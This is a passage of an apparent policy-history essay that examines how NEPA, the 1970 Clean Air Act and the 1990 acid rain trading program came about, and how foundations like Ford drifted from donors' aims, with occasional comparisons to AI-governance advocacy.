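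On July 29, 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and executives asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Clarke calls the request vague. Nuclear physicists who opposed the arms race were often outsiders by 1957, whereas many of these signatories work on the systems they want to slow down. They have better information than most of the Western scientists at Pugwash had, but their employers would lose money if they slowed down and their competitors did not.

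## Mass mobilization and expert drafting in the 1970 environmental laws

The Pugwash scientists tried to persuade a few officials in private, whereas American environmentalists also had the support of millions of voters. On April 22, 1970, about 20 million Americans, roughly one in ten, took part in the first Earth Day. On December 31, President Nixon signed amendments to the Clean Air Act far stricter than any earlier federal pollution law. But he had signed another major environmental law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), on January 1, almost four months before Earth Day. Comparing the two laws helps separate what the crowds contributed from what a few senators, professors and committee staff did.

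### Lynton Caldwell and the impact statement

Senator Henry Jackson of Washington, who chaired the Interior Committee, was troubled that nothing required federal agencies to notice when they were working against each other. In Florida, for example, the Transportation Department was helping to pay for a huge airport near Everglades National Park, which the Interior Department was supposed to protect. According to Kershner's *NEPA, the National Environmental Policy Act*, Jackson's aide William Van Ness wrote a memo in 1967 proposing a national environmental policy.

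Jackson had no money to hire an expert. The Federal Highway Administration's *Addressing the Quiet Crisis* recounts that he asked Russell Train, head of the Conservation Foundation, a private group, to pay for one. Train agreed, and the committee got Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist at Indiana University.

The bill that Jackson introduced in February 1969 only authorized research and created a council of advisers. At the single Senate hearing that April, Caldwell proposed a provision that would force agencies to act, as *Lynton Caldwell, a Founding Father of America's Environmental Magna Carta* describes. By July the committee had replaced the bill's entire text. The final version requires an agency planning a major action that would significantly affect the environment to first write a detailed statement of the effects and the alternatives, and to consult other agencies with relevant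 expertise. An agency that wants to build a dam, for instance, has to describe what the dam would do to fish and compare it with a smaller dam or none, but it may still build the dam afterward.

Public alarm over a January 1969 oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, helped the bill. But the Senate passed it by voice vote after that one day of hearings, and the House passed its version by 372 to 15. Few people seem to have realized what the new provision would do. The *New York Times* barely mentioned the provision the day after Nixon signed the law.

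The Nixon Foundation's *The Origins of the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2015) attributes the law to two ambitious rivals, Jackson and Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, and to an administration willing to compromise. Muskie, who chaired the subcommittee on air and water pollution, did not trust agencies to judge their own projects. Jackson had proposed that officials make a "finding" about environmental effects. The compromise with Muskie instead required a "detailed statement", which gave a project's opponents a document they could challenge in court.

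### Who wrote the Clean Air Act

Muskie's subcommittee wrote much of the air law in closed meetings in the summer of 1970. Daniels, Follett and Davis, in *The Making of the Clean Air Act* (2020), reconstruct the meetings from surviving notes and from interviews with staff. All but one of the people in the room smoked, and few had any record as environmentalists. The most important provisions came from different people:

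- Nixon's administration proposed national air quality standards. Muskie had preferred regional ones and in 1968 had warned against "the straitjacket of Federal standards".
- Muskie insisted that officials set the standards by what people's health required, without considering cost or whether the technology existed.
- Thomas Eagleton, a Democrat, wanted fixed deadlines. The best known required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975. The administration had aimed for 1980.
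- Howard Baker, a Republican, argued that strict rules would make companies invent what they needed to comply, an approach that courts later called technology forcing.
- Joseph Sax, a law professor at the University of Michigan, supplied the idea of citizen suits, which let ordinary people sue polluters and the government. He persuaded Senator Philip Hart, a close friend of Muskie. Muskie hated the idea but raised it as a favor.

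Two staff members, Leon Billings and Thomas Jorling, turned the senators' decisions into legal language. Jorling recalled that during one meeting, a General Motors engineer followed him to the restroom and told him the company could build a clean car if Congress required one, although its representatives were telling the senators it could not.

Billings claimed that lobbyists had no influence on these discussions. Many of the best stories about the law come from him and Jorling, and both had reason to remember the subcommittee as independent. The notes do confirm that the senators distrusted the car companies and argued about the deadlines in detail.

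### The rivalry between Nixon and Muskie

By 1970 Muskie was the leading Democrat for the 1972 presidential election, and some polls had him ahead of Nixon. In *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that competition between the two men produced a stricter law than either wanted. They called this a "politicians' dilemma", after the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. An example with invented scores shows how it works. Higher numbers are better for the politician, who wants credit from voters but would rather not harm the economy.

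| | Muskie backs a moderate bill | Muskie backs a strict bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon backs a moderate bill | Nixon 3, Muskie 3 | Nixon 1, Muskie 4 |
| Nixon backs a strict bill | Nixon 4, Muskie 1 | Nixon 2, Muskie 2 |

Nixon and Muskie each score higher with a strict bill, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose strict bills and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had stayed moderate. The argument also explains how environmentalists could win before they had much of a lobby in Washington, since the politicians were competing for the approval of voters whom nobody had yet organized.

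The sequence of proposals partly fits. In December 1969, Muskie's bill still required officials to consider technical feasibility. In February 1970, Nixon proposed a 37-point environmental program that was in many ways more aggressive than the air pollution bills Congress was then considering. Muskie introduced a broader bill in March. In May, a group working for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused him of being soft on polluters, and by September his committee had dropped the feasibility requirement and adopted the 1975 deadline.

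But Nixon does not seem to have kept proposing stricter rules to outdo Muskie. Daniels and colleagues report that he told his aide John Whitaker not to try to "out-clean" Muskie because it was impossible, and that he wanted a position between the Senate committee's and the more conservative House committee's. The rivalry also doesn't explain why Baker pushed for strict rules, since a victory for Muskie would hurt the president of Baker's own party. The rivalry explains well why Nixon took up the issue and why he signed a bill he thought too strict, but the 1975 deadline owes at least as much to Nader's criticism and the senators' anger at the car companies.

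Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, offers a different explanation. Older industrial states were already moving toward regulation, and national minimum standards kept less developed states from gaining an advantage over them. This could explain support for national air standards, but it explains less about the rules for new cars, since manufacturers sold much the same models everywhere.

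### What Earth Day left behind

Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin proposed Earth Day in 1969 as a national day of teach-ins. His small central staff sent out materials but let local people decide what to do. About 10,000 high schools and 2,000 colleges took part, and events ranged from protests to picking up litter.

The historian Adam Rome argues in *The Genius of Earth Day* (2013) that this lack of central control made the day important. Thousands of people had to find speakers, raise money and deal with the press, often for the first time. Many went on to work as environmental lobbyists, journalists and teachers. In Albion, Michigan, for example, a geology student named Walt Pomeroy led a river cleanup on Earth Day. He later founded a confederation that represented more than 100 student groups and became a regional vice president of the National Audubon Society. But people who volunteer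 to organize a cleanup already care about the environment, and Pomeroy might have had the same career without Earth Day.

Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, found a way around this problem by using the weather. Places with enthusiastic environmentalists probably had larger events, so a simple comparison of large and small events would be misleading. Whether it happened to rain on April 22, 1970, should have nothing to do with how much local people already cared. If places where it rained turned out differently years later, the spoiled events are a likely reason. Their model was roughly:

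outcome in a later year = constant + φ × (rain on Earth Day − usual rain on that date) + local characteristics + region and year effects + error

The coefficient φ measures how much the later outcome differs for each extra unit of rain. Hungerman and Moorthy estimated it for three kinds of outcome.

The opinion data came from a national survey question, asked between 1977 and 1993, on whether the government spent too little, about the right amount or too much on the environment. Among people who had been under 20 on Earth Day, about 4 millimeters more rain that day was associated with a 0.08 standard deviation increase in opposition to spending. There was no clear effect for the whole population. This pattern fits Rome's emphasis on the young, and schools had organized many of the events.

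Rainier places also had more carbon monoxide in the air from 1970 to 1988. A typical difference in rainfall went with about 0.1 parts per million more, or one twenty-fifth of the general decline over the period. In the 1980s, about 1 percent of babies on average had congenital abnormalities, and an extra 4 millimeters of rain went with an increase of at least 0.12 percentage points in that share.

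To check whether these results could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis using rainfall on about 500 other April days between 1968 and 1990. Only 2.4 percent of those days showed a stronger link with young people's opposition to spending, and 1.2 percent showed a stronger link with abnormalities. The evidence for carbon monoxide is weaker, because 8 percent of the days showed a stronger link.

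The weakest part of the study is its evidence that rain reduced attendance. In the only national survey that asked young people about protests in 1970, 48 of the 1,308 respondents reported taking part in one that year. The simplest estimate from the survey shows no link between rain and participation, though most of the others suggest that rain reduced it. The estimated effect on abnormalities also seems large for a few millimeters of rain, especially since Hungerman and Moorthy found no reliable effect on birth weight.

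Even if all the estimates are right, they cannot show whether Earth Day helped to pass the Clean Air Act. The law applied in both rainy and dry places, so comparing them leaves out any effect it had on both. The study is better evidence for Rome's claim that Earth Day had lasting local effects than for the usual claim that it changed national policy.

### The lawyers and the Ford Foundation

Public attention soon moved on, and agencies might have ignored both laws if a few new organizations had not sued. Scientists and a lawyer on Long Island had started the Environmental Defense Fund in 1967 to fight the pesticide DDT. The Natural Resources Defense Council followed in 1970 and the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, now Earthjustice, in 1971. The Environmental Defense Fund later helped design the 1990 market in pollution permits.

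The Ford Foundation helped all three. Its role was largest at the Natural Resources Defense Council, where it brought together a group of recent Yale law graduates and a group of New York lawyers who had fought a power plant on the Hudson River. The two groups had asked for money separately, and Ford gave them about $400,000 to start together. Ford also had former presidents of the American Bar Association advise it on public-interest lawsuits, which protected it from the charge that it was paying for political agitation. In October 1970 the tax authorities threatened to withdraw the tax exemptions of public-interest law groups, but they gave up within weeks after protests from Congress and the press.

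Muehlhauser's case studies for Open Philanthropy contrast environmentalism, which grew mostly through many small donors, with the conservative legal movement, which had a few large ones. The environmental litigation groups, however, needed one large foundation to hire their first lawyers, then relied increasingly on small donations from members.

The first major victory under NEPA came in 1971 in *Calvert Cliffs*, a case about a nuclear plant in Maryland. The Atomic Energy Commission had told its licensing boards that they need not consider environmental effects unless someone raised them, and a federal appeals court ruled that this made "a mockery of the Act". After that, agencies expected judges to read their environmental impact statements. Environmental groups had also used NEPA to stop the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline in 1970. The government's first statement on the road for the project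 was eight pages long, but its full statement in 1972 filled several volumes. In 1973, during an energy crisis, Congress exempted the pipeline from further review.

The air law gave the lawyers more grounds to sue because it imposed deadlines and mandatory duties on officials. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declined to set a national standard for lead in the air, the Natural Resources Defense Council sued and won in 1976. Muskie had disliked citizen suits, but they allowed a few dozen lawyers to enforce the law without another mobilization of 20 million people.

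Both laws had limits. Car companies missed the 1975 deadline, and Congress postponed it. But most new cars had catalytic converters that year, and carmakers met the main targets in the early 1980s. The Supreme Court held that under NEPA, judges could make an agency study a project's effects but could not overrule its decision. Caldwell (1979) conceded in *Is NEPA Inherently Self-Defeating?* that some criticisms of his law were well founded.

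### How the issue became partisan

Federal environmental laws in the 1970s passed by an average of 76 to 5 in the Senate and 331 to 30 in the House. In 2022, Congress passed its largest climate law without any Republican votes.

Jeffrey Heninger's *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* (AI Impacts, 2024), written as a warning for AI safety, argues that this was not inevitable. In Heninger's account, environmentalists allied themselves with Democrats, above all Al Gore, and neglected rising Republicans who might have been interested. They and their allies then lost fights over two badly designed proposals: President Clinton's 1993 tax on the energy content of fuels, which had exemptions for favored industries, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, whose approach the Senate had already unanimously rejected. Environmental groups also took positions on unrelated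 issues, which drove away people who agreed with them only about the environment. When the movement shifted its attention from local pollution to the global climate, it lost the local alliances that had crossed party lines.

Heninger admits that learning too much from a single case is risky. He also says that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks were more to blame than environmentalists, but that he concentrates on what activists can control. That focus is reasonable for someone giving advice, but it does not show how much difference better choices by activists would have made. If the companies would have recruited one party anyway, a more careful movement might only have delayed the split.

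Environmentalists had prominent Republican allies. Senator John McCain sponsored bills to limit greenhouse gases from 2003 and promised such a limit when he ran for president in 2008, but most of his party soon opposed such limits. American politics also became more partisan on guns, immigration and many other issues, for reasons that had little to do with environmentalists. Heninger's best evidence on the other side is that the environment is still not a partisan issue in some European and East Asian democracies.

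Large majorities of both parties voted to strengthen the Clean Air Act in 1990, twenty years after the first Earth Day, so none of this shows that Earth Day itself made environmental policy partisan.

### The two laws in 2025 and 2026

NEPA has lost much of its force. In 2025 the White House withdrew the regulations that had governed how all agencies wrote impact statements since the 1970s. That May the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in a case about a Utah oil railway, that judges must give agencies wide freedom to decide what a statement covers. In December the House passed, with some Democratic support, a bill to restrict lawsuits further. Many Democrats had come to think that the reviews also delayed wind farms and power lines. Caldwell's provision left decisions to the agencies, so its effect depended on how strictly judges reviewed the statements.

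The Clean Air Act has been harder to weaken, except on climate. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that it covered greenhouse gases, and in 2009 the EPA formally found that these gases endanger public health and welfare. In February 2026 the EPA repealed that finding and the vehicle greenhouse gas limits that depended on it. Environmental groups sued within days. The agency can't as easily remove the standards for long-regulated pollutants such as lead and carbon monoxide, because the Act requires it to set them.

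### Applying the four checks

Earth Day could not have prompted NEPA's main provision, because Caldwell proposed the provision in April 1969 and Nelson did not announce his plan for Earth Day until September. Its influence on the air law is harder to rule out. Nixon had called for national standards two months before Earth Day, but the strictest provisions came in the months after it.

Other countries passed similar laws without an Earth Day. Sweden adopted a broad environmental protection law in 1969, and Japan's parliament passed 14 pollution laws in December 1970, after years of local protests and lawsuits by victims of industrial poisoning. In the United States, public concern was rising before 1970, and Congress would probably have passed some kind of clean air law even without Earth Day.

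Committee notes and staff interviews show unusually clearly which people shaped which provisions. The records also show that Nixon's aides watched the polls and that he measured his proposals against Muskie's. They provide less direct evidence of Earth Day's effect on Nixon, which would have come mainly from making Muskie's issue more popular.

Visible pollution, the oil spill and the presidential race are all serious alternatives to Earth Day as explanations for the air law. Earth Day most likely made the law stricter by making opposition look politically dangerous, which mattered because the law imposed large costs on a powerful industry. NEPA needed much less public pressure because it named no industry and hardly anyone foresaw its costs. A few drafters decided what would remain of both laws once public attention faded. The air law's deadlines and duties have lasted better than NEPA's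 requirement to write an environmental impact statement.

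## Emissions trading from economists' proposal to the 1990 acid rain program

The most unusual part of the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act dealt with acid rain, which forms when sulfur dioxide, mostly from coal-fired power plants, turns into acid in the air and falls hundreds of miles away. Congress limited the total sulfur dioxide that power plants could emit and let their owners buy and sell permission to emit. Economists had proposed such markets in the 1960s.

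### How trading lowers the cost

Suppose two power plants each emit 20,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year, and the government wants to reduce their total to 30,000 tons. The first plant can cut a ton for $200 by burning cleaner coal, while the second needs equipment that costs $600 a ton. The government could order each plant to cut 5,000 tons. Or it could give each plant 15,000 allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, and let them trade. The first plant would then cut 10,000 tons and sell its 5,000 spare allowances to the second, which would cut nothing.

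| | Equal cuts | Trading at $400 per allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Tons cut by first plant | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Tons cut by second plant | 5,000 | 0 |
| First plant's net cost | $1 million | $0 |
| Second plant's net cost | $3 million | $2 million |
| Total cost | $4 million | $2 million |

Total emissions are the same either way, and any price between $200 and $600 leaves both owners better off. Officials don't need to know which plant can cut cheaply, because the owners find out by trading.

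The total cost also doesn't depend on who gets the allowances. If the government gave 10,000 to the first plant and 20,000 to the second, the first would still make all the cuts for $2 million but would bear the whole cost. Legislators can therefore favor one plant over another without adding pollution or raising the total cost, as long as trading is cheap and easy.

### What the economists contributed

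*The Origins and Practice of Emissions Trading* (Gorman and Solomon, 2002) traces the theory to Ronald Coase's 1960 article on social cost. Economists had usually recommended taxing a factory for the damage its smoke did to, say, a neighboring laundry. Coase pointed out that it might be cheaper for the laundry to move, and argued that the two owners should ideally bargain over the best solution.

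Thomas Crocker (1966), writing about air, and John Dales (1968), writing about water, turned this into a plan for governments to auction rights to pollute. Dales thought that where a market was feasible, "no policy-maker can afford to do without one", a line Cramton (2000) repeats in *A Review of Markets for Clean Air*. But this early work often left unclear whether the government or the bidders would decide how much pollution to allow, and many people feared that economics would determine how clean their air was.

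David Montgomery (1972) assumed that the government had already set the limit. He proved that firms trading permits to reduce their own costs could meet that limit at the lowest total cost. This gave environmentalists less reason to object, since the market would only divide up a total that elected officials had chosen. These economists said little about how to measure emissions or how to distribute permits other than by auction.

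### Trials at the Environmental Protection Agency

The EPA began to allow trading because many regions missed the 1975 deadline for meeting national air standards under the 1970 Clean Air Act. Officials could not let a new factory add pollution to these regions, but banning new factories was politically impossible. In 1976 Paul DeFalco, the head of the agency's San Francisco office, ruled that a company could build in California if it offset its emissions with larger cuts elsewhere in the area.

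Few companies bought offsets from each other. When Jack Evans wanted to build an oil refinery in Virginia, EPA officials suggested that he pay a competitor to clean up its refinery, which he thought absurd. Most firms instead replaced their own old equipment.

In 1979 the EPA introduced "bubbles", which let a company treat several smokestacks as one source, and "banking", which let it save credits for later. A 3M adhesive tape plant in Pennsylvania had to cut solvent emissions from each production line by 74 percent. Under a bubble, it made the whole cut on a few lines and saved several million dollars. But companies nearly always used bubbles within a single plant, as the Cato Institute (1987) reported.

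Environmental groups distrusted these programs, with some reason. Under a policy called netting, companies could avoid the strict standards for new equipment by cutting emissions elsewhere on the same site. One analysis found that netting had added 173,000 pounds of hydrocarbons a day to Southern California's air between 1976 and 1986. Officials often could not tell whether a credit represented a real cut, because they had no reliable record of what older factories had been emitting.

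The removal of lead from gasoline went better. From late 1982, a refiner that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the difference to one that used more. The EPA could check refiners' reports against the lead manufacturers' sales records and didn't have to approve each trade. More than half of refineries took part at the peak in 1985. Some companies cheated by exaggerating how much gasoline they sold, but the program removed lead faster than expected and saved about $250 million a year compared with a uniform rule.

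Officials learned that trading needed a fixed total, a quantity they could measure, and penalties for cheating. They also got used to giving permits to existing polluters in proportion to past use, a practice Gorman and Solomon think deserved more debate.

### Project 88 and the new president

Members of Congress introduced more than 70 acid rain bills before 1989 and passed none of them, according to *Crossing the Aisle to Cleaner Air* (McCauley, Barron and Coleman, 2008). President Reagan opposed new controls. Legislators from Appalachia and the Midwest, where miners dug high-sulfur coal, wanted any law to require scrubbers, which remove sulfur from a power plant's smoke, so that utilities would keep buying local coal. Western states, which already burned cleaner coal, did not want to pay for scrubbers.

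The policy window, in Kingdon's sense, opened in 1988. George H. W. Bush was behind in the polls that summer, and his campaign used the environment to set him apart from Reagan. On August 31 he promised to cut sulfur dioxide by "millions of tons". After the election, George Mitchell of Maine, who wanted an acid rain law, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader.

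That May two senators had started a study called Project 88 to give both presidential candidates new environmental proposals. John Heinz was a Republican from Pennsylvania, which mined high-sulfur coal, and Timothy Wirth was a Democrat from Colorado, which mined low-sulfur coal. They were friends from school, and both their wives sat on the board of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF). They raised $100,000 in a day and hired Robert Stavins, an economist who had worked for EDF. Within two months Stavins had collected papers from experts and written a draft that recommended tradable permits for acid rain.

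The study had little effect on the campaign debates but became useful afterward. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Political History of Cap and Trade* recounts that EDF's president, Fred Krupp, phoned Bush's counsel, C. Boyden Gray, and urged him to use trading against acid rain. Gray needed little persuading. He had worked on the lead program and had known Krupp since 1986, and while Bush was vice president, he had already asked budget officials to study sulfur dioxide trading.

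Some EPA officials preferred to choose the equipment for each power plant. John Schmitz, Gray's deputy, recalled bringing Project 88 to meetings to argue against these officials. The agency's consultants estimated that conventional rules would cost utilities $6 billion to $7 billion a year, and that even very limited trading would reduce this to $3.3 billion. Roger Porter, who led the White House team, said the two senators' support gave skeptical legislators "some cover".

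Environmental groups had long demanded a cut of 10 million tons a year and a cap on the emissions that remained. EDF shared this goal but, unlike most of the others, wanted to use trading to reach it. The other groups debated a motion to censure EDF, partly because it had talked to Republicans. The head of the Sierra Club objected that the plan would create a right to pollute. Heinz replied that polluters had always had that right and would now have to pay for it, but the law gave them nearly all of their allowances free. The groups eventually accepted trading because Bush proposed both the cut and the cap.

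### Sharing out the allowances

Joskow and Schmalensee write in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* that people involved expected the allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year once the program was fully running. Congress wrote the rules for distributing them into the law.

For the first phase, from 1995 to 1999, the basic formula gave each of the dirtiest generating units allowances to emit 2.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide for every million British thermal units (Btu) of heat it had used per year in 1985–87. A unit that had used 40 trillion Btu a year got 50,000 allowances. If it emitted 4 pounds per million Btu, or 80,000 tons a year, its owner had to cut 30,000 tons or buy allowances to cover them.

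Legislators then added exceptions. Plants that installed scrubbers received bonus allowances, which helped high-sulfur coal, and Ohio, Indiana and Illinois got extra allowances. For the second phase, which began in 2000, the law had about 30 separate allocation provisions, some of which rewarded plants that were already clean. With these favors, total allocations soon exceeded the cap. Joe Goffman, who had moved from EDF to the staff of the Senate environment committee, had helped insert a clause that required the EPA to reduce everyone's allocation proportionally if this happened. The EPA eventually had to cut allocations by about 10 percent, so the favors came at other plants' expense and did not add to pollution.

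Congress never voted separately on the allocation of allowances. Joskow and Schmalensee estimated how members would have voted if they had considered only their own states' shares, and concluded that the actual allocation would have beaten plausible alternatives. They also found that states that mined and burned high-sulfur coal got fewer allowances than simpler formulas would have given them. Some of these states' legislators seem to have cared more about miners' jobs than about allowances. Byrd proposed paying displaced miners half their salary and benefits for three years, but his proposal narrowly failed after Bush threatened to veto the bill. The Senate passed its bill by 89 to 11, and the House passed its own by 401 to 21.

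### Emissions, costs and health

The final cap was 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980. Schmalensee and Stavins report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2012) that power plant emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although coal-fired plants generated 25 percent more electricity. Emissions fell to the cap in 2007 and to 5.1 million tons by 2010, partly because utilities had installed scrubbers to prepare for a stricter rule. Monitors measured each plant's emissions continuously, and owners paid $2,000 for every ton they could not cover with allowances, so nearly all complied.

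Schmalensee, as a White House economist, and Stavins, through Project 88, both helped create the program, but they conclude that the government made a good decision for the wrong reason. The program cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year and produced benefits of $59 billion to $116 billion. Ecosystems, which Congress had meant to protect, accounted for only about $0.5 billion of the benefits, because acidified lakes and forests recover slowly. More than 95 percent came from better human health. Sulfur dioxide forms fine particles that people inhale, and researchers learned mostly after 1990 how deadly these particles are.

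Cheaper rail transport also accounts for some of the fall in emissions. Wyoming and Montana have cheap low-sulfur coal, but most coal-fired plants are far to the east. Congress deregulated freight rates in 1976 and 1980, and the average cost of shipping this coal to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Many plants switched to it for that reason alone, and emissions at the plants in the program were falling before the program began. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to the railroads and two-thirds to the program.

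Estimates of how much trading saved range from 15 to 90 percent, depending on what the government would otherwise have done. The savings are smaller compared with a uniform emissions limit, because cheaper low-sulfur coal would have lowered the cost of meeting that limit too. But if Congress had required scrubbers everywhere, utilities would have had to pay for them no matter how cheap low-sulfur coal became. This is the more realistic comparison, because earlier acid rain proposals had mostly required scrubbers.

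### The end of the sulfur market

Lowering the cap made sense once scientists understood the health effects, but the 1990 law did not let the EPA do it. President George W. Bush asked Congress for a tighter cap in 2002, but his bill died in committee in 2005. That year the EPA tried to get the same result through a regulation that would have made power companies in the eastern states give up three allowances, instead of one, for each ton they emitted. Allowance prices had stayed low for a decade but rose above $1,200 in 2005 as companies prepared for the change.

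North Carolina and others sued over the EPA's rule. The Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent emissions that keep another state from meeting air standards, but the rule let an upwind plant buy allowances and continue polluting downwind states. On July 11, 2008, a federal appeals court agreed that the EPA could not ignore where pollution came from and where it went. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day.

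The EPA's replacement rule in 2011 set a separate limit for each state and allowed little trading between states. Plants had to meet the state limits whether or not they held federal allowances, so hardly anyone needed to buy allowances. At the 2012 auction, allowances sold for 56 cents each. The pollution did not return, because the new limits were stricter than the old cap.

### The carbon bill

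In June 2009 the House passed a bill that would have capped carbon dioxide emissions across the economy and let companies trade emission allowances. The vote was 219 to 212, with support from 83 percent of Democrats and 4 percent of Republicans. In 1990, 87 percent of Republicans in each chamber had voted for the acid rain program. The Senate gave up on a companion bill in July 2010 without a vote.

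Schmalensee and Stavins blame party polarization, along with conservatives who took an approach that Republican presidents had promoted and attacked it as "cap-and-tax". *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments* (Chan, 2012) likewise suggests that this hostility may have been more about climate policy than about trading. The voting figures support both accounts, since Congress considered much the same method in both cases.

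But a carbon cap was also harder to pass. The sulfur program at first affected 110 power plants, whose owners could buy cleaner coal or scrubbers. A carbon cap would have raised the price of gasoline and electricity for nearly everyone, during a severe recession, and coal plants had no comparably cheap way to comply. President Obama's proposal to auction all the allowances had made it easier to call the cap a tax. The bill's sponsors then promised to give most of the allowances away in the early years, as Congress had in 1990, which won just enough votes to pass the House.

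### Applying the four checks

Economists had worked out the theory by 1972, well before the 1990 law. But Gorman and Solomon regard the first trading programs as an unintended consequence of the 1970 Clean Air Act. Officials who wanted to let factories expand could have arrived at offsets without reading Montgomery. Project 88 came later, after Gray had become interested in trading.

Without the economists, Congress might have passed something like the Senate environment committee's own bill. The committee's staff saw no reason to abandon conventional regulation and left trading out, and the White House estimated that the bill would cost twice as much as Bush's proposal. West Germany had used conventional regulation in 1983, when it set limits that forced large power plants to install scrubbers, and its emissions fell steeply within a few years. Sulfur dioxide could therefore be cut without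 trading, though trading made the cuts cheaper.

Bush thanked Project 88 by name when he announced his proposal in June 1989, which is unusually direct documentary evidence of a policy study's influence. The accounts of how officials used the study are weaker evidence, because they come mostly from interviews with participants, in a case study that McCauley and colleagues produced in partnership with the Heinz family's foundations.

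The election and the change of Senate leader are the main rival explanations for why a law passed at all. The interests of coal regions may also explain part of its design. Goffman thought the White House might have deliberately sided with low-sulfur coal because its supporters had more votes in Congress. But any rule that let utilities choose their fuel would have pleased those supporters, so their influence doesn't explain why the law included trading.

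Bush and Mitchell would most likely have agreed on some acid rain law anyway. The economists and EDF were probably the reason it used trading, and the lower expected cost may have helped Bush choose a 10-million-ton cut over the 8-million-ton option he was considering. Project 88 cost only about $100,000, but it could draw on nearly 30 years of economic research and on the EPA's experience with lead.

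## How donors keep or lose control of a foundation's purpose

Project 88 needed little money, but the free-market economists and conservative lawyers needed a great deal over several decades, and much of it came from private foundations. A foundation can outlive its founder and may then spend the money on causes the founder would have opposed. This can result from mission drift, an organization's gradual departure from the purpose its founders or donors set. Some donors try to prevent it with a spend-down foundation, which plans to give away all its money and close by a set time.

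### How a foundation drifts

A foundation can drift from its founder's purpose without anyone acting in bad faith. Founders usually fill the first board with relatives and business associates who know what the founder wants. Once the founder dies, nobody can settle disagreements about those wishes, and the trustees have to interpret whatever the founder wrote down, which may be only a sentence or two. Trustees usually choose their own successors, so after two or three rounds of replacement the board may consist entirely of people who never met the founder.

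Large foundations also hire specialists in fields such as health, education and law, who bring the standards of their professions and want the respect of peers outside the foundation. Trustees have the final vote, but only on the proposals that staff choose to send them.

A permanent endowment removes the outside pressure that might correct a change in a foundation's purpose. A company that ignores its customers loses sales, and a charity that offends its donors loses gifts, but a foundation funded by its investments needs neither. American law requires it to pay out about 5 percent of its assets a year for charitable purposes, but not to follow wishes that the founder never put in writing.

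### Henry Ford II's resignation

Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, started the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. According to Ford and Walker, in *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended their estrangement*, the foundation's charter covered "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947, and their bequests of company shares made it the largest foundation in the world. Taxes were one reason for the bequests. If the Ford children had inherited the shares, they would have owed more than $300 million in taxes and might have had to sell control of the company to pay it.

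Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, signed away the family's control of the Ford Foundation in 1948, which left him and his brother Benson with two votes on a board of 16, according to Philanthropy Daily's *Joel Fleishman Muddies the Waters of Philanthropic History* (2018). In 1952 he told a congressional committee that the foundation had so much money that "it would hardly be right for one family to have the decision". He also appointed the committee that wrote the foundation's program. In 1973 he said he still thought the program was good but called himself "stupid" for having enlarged the board.

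By 1974 the Ford Foundation had sold all its Ford Motor shares and no longer depended on the company. McGeorge Bundy, a former White House national security adviser who had been its president since 1966, made legal reform one of the foundation's main interests. The trustees worried that the public-interest law firms he wanted to fund would be too political, but former bar association presidents on an advisory committee reassured them. According to Philanthropy Daily's review of Steven Teles's book, Henry Ford II's personal lawyer also sat on that committee, yet all the legal grants went ahead.

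The family's quarrel with Bundy was mostly about the Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit. The first Henry Ford had given generously to the hospital, which served many poor patients and needed money by the early 1970s. Bundy turned Benson down three times and told Henry Ford II that the foundation did not give to hospitals. Robert McNamara, by then a trustee, persuaded Bundy to relent, and the foundation gave $100 million on the understanding that it would give no more. Capital Research Center's *Ford Abandons Detroit*, written from a conservative point of view, reports that Henry Ford II compared getting the money to "pulling teeth". Another trustee replied that it should have been difficult, and asked whether any other hospital had received so much.

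Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in December 1976. In his letter he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that little in its work acknowledged this. He also thought the staff were becoming closed to outside ideas. But he praised the foundation's "magnificent record of achievement" and said he wasn't accusing its staff of being socialists. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* notes that the press focused on his remarks about capitalism, and that conservative donors have used the story as a warning ever since.

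### Whether Ford drifted at all

In *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, Fleishman (2018) argues that the Ford Foundation could not have departed from its donors' intent because they never stated one. Henry Ford II approved its mission, had a large say in choosing its leaders and stayed on the board for more than 30 years. Fleishman thinks Ford mainly regretted losing control.

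Philanthropy Daily fairly objects that Fleishman leaves out the hospital. The first Henry Ford gave most of his charitable money to the hospital and to a museum and historical village near Detroit. His grandson said in 1978 that he wished he had given a third of the foundation's money to the hospital and another third to the museum and village. But the founders could have written these preferences into the charter, and they chose much broader wording instead.

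Darren Walker, who became the foundation's president in 2013, defended its later work in a 2015 essay using Henry Ford II's phrase "creature of capitalism". He argued that such a creature should strengthen capitalism by reducing inequality. Ford, who had disliked the grants to public-interest lawyers, probably meant something else. Walker also repaired relations with the family. The foundation contributed $125 million to the settlement that ended Detroit's bankruptcy, and in 2019 Henry Ford III joined its board.

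There is a good case that the foundation adapted sensibly. After Medicare and Medicaid began in the mid-1960s, the federal government paid for much of the hospital care that had once depended on charity. The legal grants that troubled Henry Ford II also helped start the groups that enforced the environmental laws of 1970. Trustees who can change course may be better for a donor who simply wants to benefit the public, but if the donor has a particular political aim, they may end up funding its opponents.

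### The Olin Foundation

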